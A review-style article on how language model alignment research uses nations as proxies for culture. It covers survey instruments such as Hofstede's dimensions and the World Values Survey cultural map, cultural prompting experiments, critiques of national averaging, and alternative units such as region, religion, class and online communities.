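# Nation-states as a proxy for culture in language model alignment research

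## How countries came to stand for cultures in language model research

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, and some parts of the world wrote far more of it than others. Researchers have therefore tried to measure whose opinions the models reflect, such as whether a model answers questions about religion, family, authority or trust more like Finns or more like Jordanians. They call the similarity between a model's answers and those of a human group the model's cultural alignment with that group. The group they have usually chosen is the population of a country.

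In this research, the country serves as a proxy for culture, a measurable attribute that a study uses in place of culture itself. Some proxy is hard to avoid, because culture is usually defined loosely as a group's way of life. That includes food, clothing and places of worship as well as beliefs, and no questionnaire covers all of it. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviews some 90 papers and finds that most use region or language as the proxy and none explicitly defines culture. The choice of proxy also determines which group's answers a study treats as one culture. A study that uses the country treats everyone in Nigeria as belonging to one culture, and everyone in Switzerland as belonging to another.

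### The instruments: Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map

Language model researchers did not invent this habit. They took it over, along with the data, from two traditions in social science.

The older one goes back to Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who worked at IBM. Between 1967 and 1973 he collected answers from over 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions, according to *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*, a university course handout by Boyd. He averaged the answers within each country, then ran a factor analysis on the averages to find a few underlying patterns. He got four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept hierarchy), individualism versus collectivism, masculinity versus femininity, and uncertainty avoidance. Later work added long-term orientation and indulgence. Each country has a score on each dimension, from roughly 0 to 100 according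 to Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture*.

Hofstede averaged survey answers by country before he looked for patterns, so his dimensions describe differences between countries and don't naturally apply to individuals. He seems to have been flexible about using countries as the unit. The Geert Hofstede online exhibition says he saw them as "no more than a convenient proxy for societies" and could sometimes show regional differences within them. The scores also depend on who answered the survey. *Frequently asked questions*, from The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes the scores, attributes a sharp cut in the American individualism score partly to the original IBM sample being mostly Caucasian.

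The second tradition rests on the World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated in national samples since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, is the usual benchmark for cultural alignment. The European Values Study asks many of the same questions, and analysts often merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys. Each row of the merged data is one person, so researchers don't have to aggregate the responses by country.

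The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel did add them up, and their cultural map is now the best-known picture of the results. It places each country on two axes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page explains the horizontal one as running from bare survival to quality of life, trust and self-realisation, and the vertical one as running from religious belief and respect for authority up to secular and rational values. Ten indicators go into it:

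- happiness, trust in other people, and national pride
- respect for authority, and whether the respondent has signed a petition
- the importance of God, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable
- an index of post-materialism (roughly, ranking a say in public life above order and prices) and an index of autonomy

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from the 2005 to 2022 surveys and set out how ten answers become a point. They standardised every answer, so that a question on a four-point scale and one on a ten-point scale count alike. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of answers along which respondents differ most, and kept the two strongest sums, rotated so that they are easier to interpret. Every respondent now had two numbers, PC1 and PC2, which the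 official recipe rescales:

- horizontal position = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
- vertical position = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Until the last step, each point on the map represented a person. Tao and colleagues then averaged the positions of all respondents in a country for each survey year, and averaged the years. The data contained 393,536 responses from 112 countries and territories. They dropped five that had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions, which left 107 points, each representing roughly 3,500 people.

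The two axes capture 39 percent of the variation among individual answers. Inglehart and Welzel report that they capture more than 70 percent of the variation between nations, so the map summarizes differences between countries much better than differences between people. According to the World Values Survey association, successive waves since the early 1980s have reproduced both axes, and the countries' relative positions have been very stable.

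In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model write 93,312 fictional people and answer the ten questions as each of them. On the map, these personas spread far wider than the countries. This is suggestive at most, because the researchers built one persona for every possible combination of ten traits, including combinations that hardly anyone has.

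### The standard study

With the survey data in hand, a typical study of cultural alignment goes like this.

1. The researchers pick multiple-choice questions that a survey has put to people in many countries.
2. They reduce each country's respondents to one summary: an average, the share of people choosing each option, or the modal answer, which is the answer that the largest number chose.
3. They put the same questions to a language model without mentioning any country. Tao and colleagues opened with "You are an average human being" and nine variants of it, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results so that no single wording would decide the matter.
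4. They repeat the questions with cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. In Tao and colleagues' version the model reads "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand".
5. They compute a distance between the model's answers and each country's summary. A smaller distance counts as better cultural alignment.

The choice of summary in step 2 largely determines the calculation in step 5. Tao and colleagues placed each model on the map by the same method as people, then measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the model and the country's dot. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, took a majority vote among each country's respondents on every question, added up the squared differences between the model's answers and the majority answers, and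 converted the total into a score out of 100.

The remaining method, comparing whole distributions of answers, keeps most of the human data. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability that the model assigned to each answer with the share of a country's respondents who chose it. The similarity score for a question is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. With logarithms to base 2, that distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The paper averages the scores over all questions.

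Much of the variation within each country is lost before the model answers any questions. Tao and colleagues also set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero, and in several prompts they explicitly ask for the answers of an average or typical person. Each side of the comparison is therefore a single summary point instead of a population's range of answers.

### From GlobalOpinionQA to the cultural map

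Researchers had given language models survey questions before 2023, but the practice of comparing models with national populations owes much of its present form to GlobalOpinionQA. Durmus and colleagues, then at the AI company Anthropic, published this dataset in June 2023. Its 2,556 questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (353). The design followed earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, who had compared models with demographic groups in the United States. Durmus and colleagues extended the comparison worldwide and replaced those groups with countries.

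They tested a single Anthropic model in three ways. When they asked the questions as written, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked how someone from a named country would respond, its answers moved closest to that country's. When they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country, its answers did not move closest to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Xu and colleagues gave two further reasons for preferring places to languages: English speakers do not share one set of values, and a model may do badly in Chinese because its Chinese is weak.

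Durmus and colleagues were wary of their own success in prompting a model with country names. One Pew question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31 percent of Russians said it was unacceptable and 42.1 percent said it was acceptable. Without a country in the prompt, the model assigned a probability of 0.8 percent to "unacceptable". When asked to answer as a Russian, it assigned 73.9 percent to "unacceptable" and 0.5 percent to "acceptable", with an explanation about traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. The prompt led the model to overestimate Russian disapproval by more than 40 percentage points and miss the most common Russian answer.

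Tao and colleagues introduced the cultural map to this research and included many more countries. The current version of their study covers five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. When the prompt named no country, all five were near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe on the map. GPT-4o, the newest, was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Cultural prompting reduced its average distance to the countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought it closer to 71 percent of them.

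The average hides some odd changes for individual countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, a very close match. For Finland, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so the model resembled Finns much less after being told to be Finnish. The distance also increased markedly for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Taiwan.

The method spread quickly, partly because it requires only ten questions, one sentence added to the prompt and one distance calculation. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* applied cultural prompting to attitudes about depression and therapy, and found effects that seemed to vary with the model. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the Tao study on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found the same Western lean. Adding a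 country to the prompt reduced the average distance for all five models. In the best case, Meta's Llama 3.3, it fell from 2.22 to 0.97.

By then researchers were also using the point that summarises each country on the map as a target for optimisation. Eren and colleagues used software to search for the prompt wording that minimises the distance between a model's answers and a set of countries, then tested the winning prompts on countries left out of the search. For Llama 4, the average distance fell to 0.82, against 2.01 with the handwritten prompt. Xu and colleagues had already retrained a model, Llama 3 8B, to answer differently for each of 18 countries. Under the same plain country prompt, however, their basic version gained only about one point on the 100-point scale. When researchers optimise towards a country's summary, any flaw in the summary passes into the model. Eren and colleagues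 caution that the ten questions are still a proxy, and that a shorter distance on the map need not mean culturally appropriate behaviour in a longer conversation.

### When a country is divided

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that averaging the answers within a country overlooks significant differences of opinion there, and they call this a simplifying assumption they had to make. In their discussion, they add that "it is unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions".

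Two countries can have the same average answer to a survey question even if their people answer very differently. In one of the ten WVS questions used to make the map, respondents rate how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). Suppose that in a hypothetical country A, half the people answer 1 and half answer 10, while in country B, half answer 5 and half answer 6. Both countries average 5.5.

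If a model answers 5 half the time and 6 half the time, its average matches both countries' averages perfectly. That is a fair result for B, where everyone is within a point of any answer the model gives. But nobody in A is a lukewarm believer, and each of the model's answers is at least 4 points away from every person there.

The cultural map does not show how much people within a country disagree. Its positions are weighted sums, so, missing answers aside, a country's position depends only on its average answer to each of the ten questions. Two countries with the same ten averages appear at the same point, even if most people in one hold moderate views and people in the other are sharply divided over religion.

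The modal answer has a different and worse problem. In A, people are split evenly between 1 and 10, so one person changing their mind would decide which one represents the country. A model trained on that answer would be exactly right for half the population and 9 points off for the other half.

Comparing whole distributions reveals the problem, at least on a single question. Under the GlobalOpinionQA measure, the model that answers 5 or 6 scores a similarity of 1 with country B and 0 with country A. The measure penalizes stereotypes less: a model that always answers 1, which represents only half of country A, still scores about 0.44 with A.

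Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, take up the doubt that Durmus and colleagues raised, and argue that distribution measures also ignore disagreement within a group. That seems too strong for a single question, as the example shows, but they have a point about many questions taken together. Suppose country A also splits down the middle on abortion. The devout half and the anti-abortion half might be the same people, which would make two camps, or the two opinions might be unrelated. The GlobalOpinionQA score would be identical either way, because it is calculated separately for each question and doesn't measure which answers go together in one person. It also doesn't show whether the believers live in the north, belong to one ethnic group or are mostly over sixty, which a model would need to pick up to answer any of them well.

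Researchers who accept all this still disagree about whether to use countries to represent cultures. Some would keep the country as the unit because they think national differences are real, comparable data exist for them, and a rough summary is better than none. Others would use smaller or cross-cutting groups, such as regions, religions, generations or communities that straddle a border, wherever people's answers vary more with those groups than with country. Still others reject any fixed unit. Like many anthropologists, they hold that culture lies in meanings people work out in particular situations, which no list of groups or questionnaire can capture.

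## The case for using the country as the unit

Defenders of the country as the unit make different claims. Some hold that nations are cultures. They argue that people absorb the values of the nation they grow up in, and that once you know someone's nation, their religion, language or class adds little information about their values. Others claim only that good data exist mainly at the country level, which could be true even if nations are not cultures.

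### Nations as gravitational fields

Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) make the boldest version of the claim about culture in *On "Nationology"*. Critics had objected that a person's country explains little about that person's values, and that countries vary too much internally to count as cultures. Akaliyski and colleagues reply that culture is by definition something a group has, so focusing on differences between individuals contradicts the concept.

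Hofstede's definition of culture is collective in the same way. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* quotes it as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group or category of people apart from others. But companies and villages can also have a culture in this sense, so those who defend using the country as the unit need a further reason to choose it.

Akaliyski and colleagues compare each nation's central cultural tendency to a gravitational field that pulls people into its orbit as they grow up. Other forces also pull on them, but subcultures stay within the limited orbit of the national culture. On this view, a Catholic farmer in Bavaria and an atheist student in Hamburg may disagree about a great deal, but both fall within a recognisably German range.

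They tested the picture on World Values Survey data. Welzel lists the main results in World Values Survey's *Nationology* (2021), a short summary on the survey's website:

- Individuals' values form concentric circles around the centre of their nation.
- When the researchers average people's values by town or region, nations capture most of the variation between those averages.
- Groups from inside five large countries, plotted together, form distinct national clusters.
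- Ethnic, linguistic, religious and socio-demographic groups add a negligible amount of explained variance to what nations already capture.

The circles are weak evidence on their own because people usually scatter around their group's average, whatever the group is. The result about towns and regions relies on what the paper calls the "miracle of aggregation", which is easiest to see with made-up numbers.

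Suppose the total variance in people's answers to a question is 100, of which 15 lies between nations, 5 between regions of the same nation, and 80 between people in the same region. Country then accounts for 15 percent of the variance between individuals. If we average the answers of 100 people in each region, the 80 falls to 0.8, because averaging divides the variance between people by the number of people averaged. The 15 and the 5 stay the same. Country now accounts for 15 / (15 + 5 + 0.8), or 72 percent, of the variance between regional averages.

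Both percentages are correct and describe the same people's values, but they measure different things. Akaliyski and colleagues reasonably point out that when someone misreads a question or answers carelessly, the error looks like a difference between people in the same country, so the 15 percent is probably too low. However, averaging removes sincere disagreement along with these errors. That may be fine for comparing societies, but it is more of a concern for a language model, which usually talks to one person at a time.

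The claim about ethnic, linguistic and religious groups matters more, because averaging alone would not produce it. But the result depends on the order of the calculation, because nationality and religion overlap heavily. Most Thais are Buddhists, for example, and most Poles are Catholics. If researchers first measure how much nationality explains and then how much religion adds, they attribute everything the two share to nationality. Starting with religion would give it some of that credit. "Negligible" therefore means that religion adds little once nationality is accounted for, though religion could still explain a good deal by itself.

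### Regions that cluster by nation

Michael Minkov, who co-wrote *On "Nationology"*, had worked on a related test with Hofstede nine years earlier. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) asked whether regions would group by nation if the sorting procedure had no information about borders. The rough outline of their method below follows the description in van Pinxteren (2019), *National Culture and Africa Revisited*.

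1. They took survey data for 299 regions, which belonged to 28 countries. These countries were in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, the English-speaking world, and East and Southeast Asia.
2. They settled on 26 World Values Survey questions about values, including what parents think children should learn, and compared the regions on their answers.
3. They ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which starts with every region on its own and keeps merging the most similar ones. Two regions count as similar if their scores rise and fall together across the questions.
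4. They stopped at as many clusters as there were countries, and checked whether each cluster matched a nation.

Africa is a hard test for the theory because colonial powers drew the borders there with little regard for language or culture. Minkov and Hofstede compared 64 regions in seven African countries, and 58 of them (more than 90 percent) clustered with the other regions of their own nation. The exceptions were three of Burkina Faso's 13 regions and three of Zambia's nine. If decades of shared government can make such regions more alike, the same should happen more easily in nations elsewhere.

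Some of Minkov and Hofstede's choices probably helped the regions cluster by nation. They arrived at the 26 questions by trial and error. When regions of several nations landed in one cluster, they looked further down the tree for smaller clusters that did match nations.

Van Pinxteren's main doubt is about the regions, because governments draw administrative boundaries for many reasons and some of those boundaries split ethnic groups. If a country has two very different ethnic groups, each spread evenly over two regions, both regions will have the same average as the whole country. The regions will then cluster together perfectly, and the clustering won't show the difference between the groups.

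He therefore repeated the exercise with ethnolinguistic groups, using answers to 32 questions from the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. In the 26 sub-Saharan countries for which he had more than one group, 126 of 187 groups (67 percent) clustered by nation. In the five countries that both studies covered, 87 percent of regions and 63 percent of ethnolinguistic groups clustered by nation.

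| Country | Regions in the largest cluster (Minkov and Hofstede) | Ethnolinguistic groups in the largest cluster (van Pinxteren) |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Ghana | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| Mali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 |
| South Africa | 9 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Zambia | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

Part of the gap may arise because the Afrobarometer's questions are mostly about democracy and government. People under the same president might agree about his performance without sharing many values, which would make their answers cluster by country. In a country where politics is divided by ethnicity, the same question could instead divide their answers by ethnic group.

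Even so, two thirds is a lot of national clustering for a continent with such borders, though the third that didn't cluster is too large to ignore. The pattern also varies widely by country. Botswana's nine groups formed a single cluster with no foreign members, while Uganda's 14 groups were spread over nine clusters. Van Pinxteren concludes that each country needs to be examined individually. That seems to me the right reading of his numbers, but it is awkward for any benchmark that treats all countries alike.

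Even when regions of the same country resemble one another more than they resemble foreign regions, they can differ in ways that a national average hides. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* analysed 18,768 respondents from 60 Russian regions and found a dimension running from individualism to collectivism, similar to the one that separates nations.

### Data and institutions come by country

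A researcher who doubts all of this might still use countries, because survey organisations design their samples to represent national populations. According to *ESS/EVS-based Indicators of Cultural Dimensions*, the European Social Survey (ESS), a repeated survey of attitudes and values, usually interviews 1,500 to 2,500 people per country, and the European Values Study interviews 1,000 to 2,000. With a simple random sample of 1,500, the margin of error on a percentage is about 2.5 points. A minority that makes up 5 percent of the population would contribute about 75 people, and its margin of error would be about 11 points.

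A sample that represents a nation well can still misrepresent the groups inside it. The Afrobarometer's sampling rules ensure the right proportions of each sex and age group nationally, but not within each ethnolinguistic group. Van Pinxteren had to reweight the groups by age and sex and leave out any with fewer than 50 respondents. He could not split seven of the 35 countries by ethnolinguistic group at all. In Algeria and Morocco, most respondents said they felt only a national identity, so the country was also the category they chose for themselves.

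Institutions are another reason to use the country as the unit. States set school curricula, license broadcasters and write most of the laws people live under, and companies often decide country by country where to release a product. A developer about to launch a chatbot in Kenya has to answer to Kenyan regulators and will want to know how well it works for Kenyans. Shared schools and media would also help explain how a national culture could pull people together in the way Akaliyski and colleagues describe.

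The institutional argument has limits, because law isn't always uniform within a state. India, for example, applies partly different family law to Hindus, Muslims and Christians. Needing to report results for Kenya as a whole also doesn't justify assuming that one answer suits all Kenyans. A developer could report a national figure and still measure groups within the country.

In language model research, the main alternative to using the country as the unit is using language. Xu and colleagues rejected language for their CultureSPA method, which trains a model on its own answers under different country prompts. They point out that English speakers hold varied values and that one culture can use several languages, as in the Nordic countries. They also worry that a model's weak Chinese could affect its answers, and a preliminary experiment gives this some support. Llama 3 matched Chinese survey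 answers better when they asked in English than in Chinese. If they are right, a test in the local language partly measures the model's fluency.

These are good reasons to avoid using language as the proxy, but they give little support for using the country instead. If the Nordic countries share one culture across several languages, they also share it across several states. Xu and colleagues say they classify cultures by geographical region, and in practice their 18 "cultures" are 18 countries. When they compared the countries' majority answers, they found two broad groups. One was North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand, and the other was all the remaining countries, including Bolivia and Thailand. So at least on this measure, the 18 countries didn't look much like 18 separate cultures.

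### What country labels do to models

Cultural prompting had already shown that country names have some effect on language models. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models on Hofstede's 24-question survey, first with no country in the prompt and then with China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They collected 50 sets of answers per model and condition, using the highest temperature setting so that the answers would vary. They then calculated scores on Hofstede's six dimensions and added up the gaps between the model's scores and the country's.

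When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Naming a country brought seven of the models closer to the countries named, measured by total distance across all six. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24 percent, from 1,037 to 792. Llama 3.1, the exception, moved farther from five of the six countries, and its total rose by more than a quarter.

The improvement was uneven across countries. Summed over the eight models, the distance to India fell by 22 percent and to Japan by 19 percent, but the distance to Iran rose by 4 percent and to France by 14 percent. When told to be French, all eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5's distance to the United States even fell slightly, from 87 with no country in the prompt to 75 with France.

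Those prompts were all about countries, so they can't show whether a country label affects the answers more than the language a user writes in. Jeripity Venkata (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an audit of three models across ten countries. It used ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The models answered in English or in the user's own language, and the prompts either included or left out a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other language models then rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

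The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Both columns use English prompts without a label as the baseline, and negative numbers mean more collectivist advice.

| Model | User's language, no label | English, with country label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.75 (−1.42 to −0.18) | −1.21 (−1.86 to −0.72) |
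| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.39 (−1.13 to 0.27) | −0.55 (−1.35 to 0.13) |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.32 (−1.00 to 0.28) | −0.61 (−1.28 to −0.06) |

The label had the larger estimated effect in all three models, although the intervals overlap a lot and Claude's includes zero. The baseline is also a problem. It comes from a single run that counted as the American one, and the judges were told the user's country, so they might have rated the same advice differently for an American and an Indian.

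Nigeria provides a cleaner comparison because all its prompts were in English. Without a label, the advice scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American, so the judges seem to have been fairly consistent. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to 3.78. Across the nine countries other than the United States, adding the label to a prompt in the user's own language lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.74. This drop may be modest because a question in Korean, for example, already strongly suggests where the user lives.

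With the country label in place, switching from English to the user's language mattered less. The switch made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's advice did not change significantly. The country label therefore seems to be the stronger and more consistent signal, which is some support for using it in prompts.

It is less clear whether the labels moved the advice to the right place. Adding "I am from Japan" lowered the English score to 3.50, but the audit's survey benchmark for Japan is 4.07, so the unlabelled advice was closer. Jeripity Venkata blames an outdated stereotype of Japan as group-minded. But I would not put much weight on that benchmark. It gives Japan the maximum score of 5.00 on divorce, supposedly because the national average is at the very end of the answer scale, which would require every respondent to give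 the same extreme answer. It also uses questions 71 and 75 of the World Values Survey for authority and gender roles, whereas Xu and colleagues list both questions under trust and membership of organisations.

A country's name can steer a model towards that country's average opinions even if the country is not a single culture. Models learn from text in which the word "Nigerian" appears near some opinions more often than others, so the label makes those opinions more likely. "Nurse" or "retired" would presumably shift the answers too, and few people would infer that nurses are a single culture. The label can help as long as the average Nigerian's opinions differ from the model's default answers, even if Nigerians disagree widely with each other.

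The inference also fails in the other direction. Eight models imitated French people poorly, but this is not evidence that France lacks a national culture, because the models may have learned an inaccurate picture of the French.

A more telling test would use Akaliyski and colleagues' prediction about groups. If religion adds almost nothing to nationality, then Nigerian Muslims and Nigerian Christians should give similar average answers, and a prompt that says "Nigerian" should fit both groups about as well as prompts that also name the religion. Even then, naming the religion might not help simply because the model has little information about Nigerian Muslims. Researchers have to look at how people in both groups answered to tell whether the groups are really similar.

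## The case for smaller and cross-cutting groups

Someone who suspects that Nigerian Muslims and Nigerian Christians hold different values can still measure culture with the same surveys, prompts and distance calculations, using groups that match people's answers better than countries do. People who take this view accept that groups have cultures and that researchers can measure them, but they object that studies of language models rarely check whether the country is the right group.

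### Twelve stand-ins for culture

Much of the evidence for that complaint comes from a survey by Adilazuarda and colleagues. They searched the ACL Anthology (the main archive of language technology papers), Google Scholar and two conferences for work on culture and language models. They then filtered the results by hand to 90 papers from 2020 to 2024, though they give the number as "more than 90" in the abstract. They recorded how each paper defined culture, how it tested the model, and which languages and cultures it covered.

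They therefore worked backwards from the datasets. If a paper tests whether a model knows Indonesian dishes, then food is standing in for culture and Indonesia for the group that has it. They sorted these proxies into 12 labels of two types:

- **Demographic proxies** identify the group: region, language, ethnicity, race, religion, gender or education.
- **Semantic proxies** identify the part of life: emotions and values, food and drink, social and political relations, basic actions and technology, or names.

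The two types are independent. A researcher who replaces questions about values with questions about food changes the semantic proxy, but if the respondents are still "Indonesians", the unit is the same.

Region was the most common demographic proxy, used in 37 of the 90 papers. Language was used in 35, and 17 papers used both. The 17 are probably included in the other two counts, because the survey's chart lists many papers under both headings. If so, 55 papers, or 61 percent, used region, language or both. "Region" often meant a country, though a few papers grouped countries into blocs such as the Middle East. One paper focused on the Jakarta area, on the grounds that a country may not have a single general culture.

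Coverage of semantic proxies was just as uneven. Of the 55 papers with a semantic proxy, 25 studied emotions and values, partly because instruments like the World Values Survey supply ready-made data. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no work on quantity, time, kinship, pronouns, spatial relations, the body or "aboutness", meaning which topics people in a culture care to talk about. No paper examined a model's internals to see how it represents culture, and they knew of none that worked out which proxies matter to the users of a real application.

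Race, ethnicity, gender and religion appear often in the literature, but mostly in studies of discrimination. Those studies measure how models stereotype a group, which is different from measuring the group's culture. A model could stop stereotyping the Maasai without learning anything about how they live. The choice of groups also follows Western debates about diversity, so caste, which matters a great deal in India, hardly appears.

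Adilazuarda and colleagues call it sociologically problematic to treat the West as one culture, but they think coarse groups are useful in practice for showing that models have less knowledge of non-Western life. Researchers still seem to rely on such groups. Wu and colleagues reviewed 105 cultural alignment benchmarks in 2025 and found them concentrated on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories, according to *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026).

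### What the other surveys propose

Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, wrote the earliest of the main surveys of culture in NLP (natural language processing). They describe four dimensions along which cultures vary:

- **Linguistic form and style.** Polish speakers can offer help with an imperative, which would sound rude in English.
- **Common ground.** People in a culture share knowledge that they don't need to spell out.
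- **Aboutness.** Beer reviews, a standard test for software that detects opinions, mean little where nobody drinks beer.
- **Objectives and values.** Communities want different things, including from language technology.

A researcher can use these dimensions to decide what to measure, but still has to decide whom to measure.

Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, reviewed 127 papers and divided culture into 11 elements in three branches. The ideational branch covers concepts, knowledge, values, norms and artifacts. The linguistic branch covers dialects and styles. The social branch covers relationships, context, communicative goals and demographics. Nationality is only one item under demographics, alongside income, education, location, political view and family status. Their table of datasets and similar resources lists five papers under demographics and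 19 under norms and morals.

Pawar, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models*, start from definitions of culture in anthropology and psychology, then review how researchers build cross-cultural text and image datasets and benchmarks. *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey of technical methods, describes their focus as data resources. Their survey is therefore relevant to the choice of unit mainly through the datasets, because dataset builders have to decide whom to recruit.

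The surveys by Liu and colleagues and by Adilazuarda and colleagues agree that culture is more than language, and both find that most work still follows language or country boundaries. Adilazuarda and colleagues treat demographic groups as the holders of culture, while Liu and colleagues treat demographics as one part of social interaction, which they say earlier taxonomies neglect. Adilazuarda and colleagues reply that the Liu scheme is "a little complex".

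This work does little to identify a better unit. Adilazuarda and colleagues mention Masai, Islamic, Gen Z and middle-class culture, and combinations such as the Indian middle class, but they don't test whether any of these groups predicts people's answers better than country does. Their 12 labels don't include age or class. Liu and colleagues name political view and family status but don't develop them as units. Hershcovich and colleagues suggest training methods that would balance cultures as existing methods balance languages. They leave open how large the groups should be, and the methods would first need text labelled by culture.

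### Eight alternatives to the country

Researchers have since tried some of these units, including regions in India; ethnic, religious and age groups in Singapore; and communities that cross borders. The table lists what each of eight units can capture and what a study would need in order to use it.

| Unit | What it can capture | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Local food, customs and history | A large enough sample in every region |
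| Ethnicity | Shared descent, kinship and custom | The identity people give themselves |
| Religion | Ritual, food rules and moral teaching | Affiliation and how much people practise |
| Language | Shared texts, humour and politeness | Text or answers from native speakers, with dialect |
| Generation | The events and media people grew up with | Birth years, in surveys repeated over decades |
| Class | Differences in work, money and schooling | Income, occupation and education on comparable scales |
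| Diaspora | Customs that migrants keep, mix or drop | Birthplace, parents' birthplace and years since arrival |
| Online community | Shared interests and ways of talking | Archived posts, sorted by community |

Liu and colleagues point out that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a quiz question about the Chinese version has no single right answer. Regional data would fix that. But survey regions usually follow administrative lines, an objection van Pinxteren raised about Africa, and those lines can hide the groups that matter. People also move, so a sample from Jakarta includes many who grew up elsewhere in Indonesia. It may therefore reflect big-city life more than a local tradition.

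Ethnic groups can be smaller than a country or span several, as the Maasai do in Kenya and Tanzania. But ethnic categories are hard to use because governments draw up their own lists, and people may not identify with the categories on them. A researcher who applied American census categories to India would miss caste.

Religion can account for differences that nationality misses, such as why some people in a country find a beer review offensive. But affiliation is a crude measure of religion. The World Values Survey has separate questions about how often people attend services and whether they consider themselves religious, and a Catholic might answer "never" and "no". A label like "Muslim" also covers people from Senegal to Indonesia, so it can average over national differences, just as "Nigerian" averages over religious ones.

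Language is the easiest unit for a model developer to use because text already comes sorted by language. However, Hershcovich and colleagues warn against treating a language as homogeneous. They cite a model trained on Algerian Arabic that classified the sentiment of Algerian text better than general Arabic or multilingual models did. A Spanish model, by contrast, may mix the usage of Spain and Argentina.

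A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation. If 25-year-olds are less religious than 65-year-olds, this could be because they were born later or because people become more religious as they get older. Repeated surveys help, since researchers can follow people born in the same years through successive waves. Even then, an event such as a recession may shift everyone's answers at once.

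Class is hard to define consistently across countries. A middle-class household in India and one in Norway might have very different incomes, so an absolute income threshold would put them in different classes. A relative threshold would put them together even though their lives have little in common. Education is easier to compare, but a degree has a different social meaning where 5 percent of people have one than where half do.

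**Diaspora.** Tao and colleagues' cultural prompt describes someone born and living in the same country, which excludes emigrants and immigrants. Neither the 12 labels nor Liu and colleagues' 11 elements include diaspora as a heading. National surveys usually reach few people from any one diaspora, and those few may have little in common. For example, someone who moved from Turkey to Germany last year and someone whose grandparents did so in 1960 could both count as Turkish Germans.

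### Online communities as a unit

Online communities share no territory or descent, but they leave a written record. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) treated 207 Reddit communities as separate groups and tested whether models could reproduce how each one reacted to news. All the posts are in English, date from 2020 and concern Covid-19. From each post that linked to a news article, they took up to five of the most upvoted direct comments, for a total of 9,947 comments on 2,166 articles. They used GPT-5 to label the tone of each comment, then grouped the tones into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes.

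Two Gemini models each wrote a comment on every post under three conditions. The prompt contained the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both plus the community's self-description and an instruction to reason step by step about the community's values.

Naming the community made the newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, much better at reproducing broad profiles, such as which communities were more negative on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved more gradually and did best with step-by-step reasoning. Reactions to particular articles were harder to reproduce. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comments had the right attitude 63 percent of the time without the community's name, 62 percent with it, and 60 percent with reasoning added. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the name raised the share from 59 to 63 percent.

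Wen and colleagues conclude that the gains "largely collapse" at the level of single events. That describes the older model better than the newer one, whose rank correlation with real attitudes across posts rose from 0.13 to 0.34. Wen and colleagues also found that improvements in some communities came with losses in others. Naming a community may therefore help a model predict its usual attitudes without helping much to predict its reaction to a particular event.

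The study also has a version of the modal-answer problem. It averages about 48 comments per community, and upvotes decided which comments counted. A community evenly split over lockdowns could look united if one side voted more.

### Describing a person's values instead of their group

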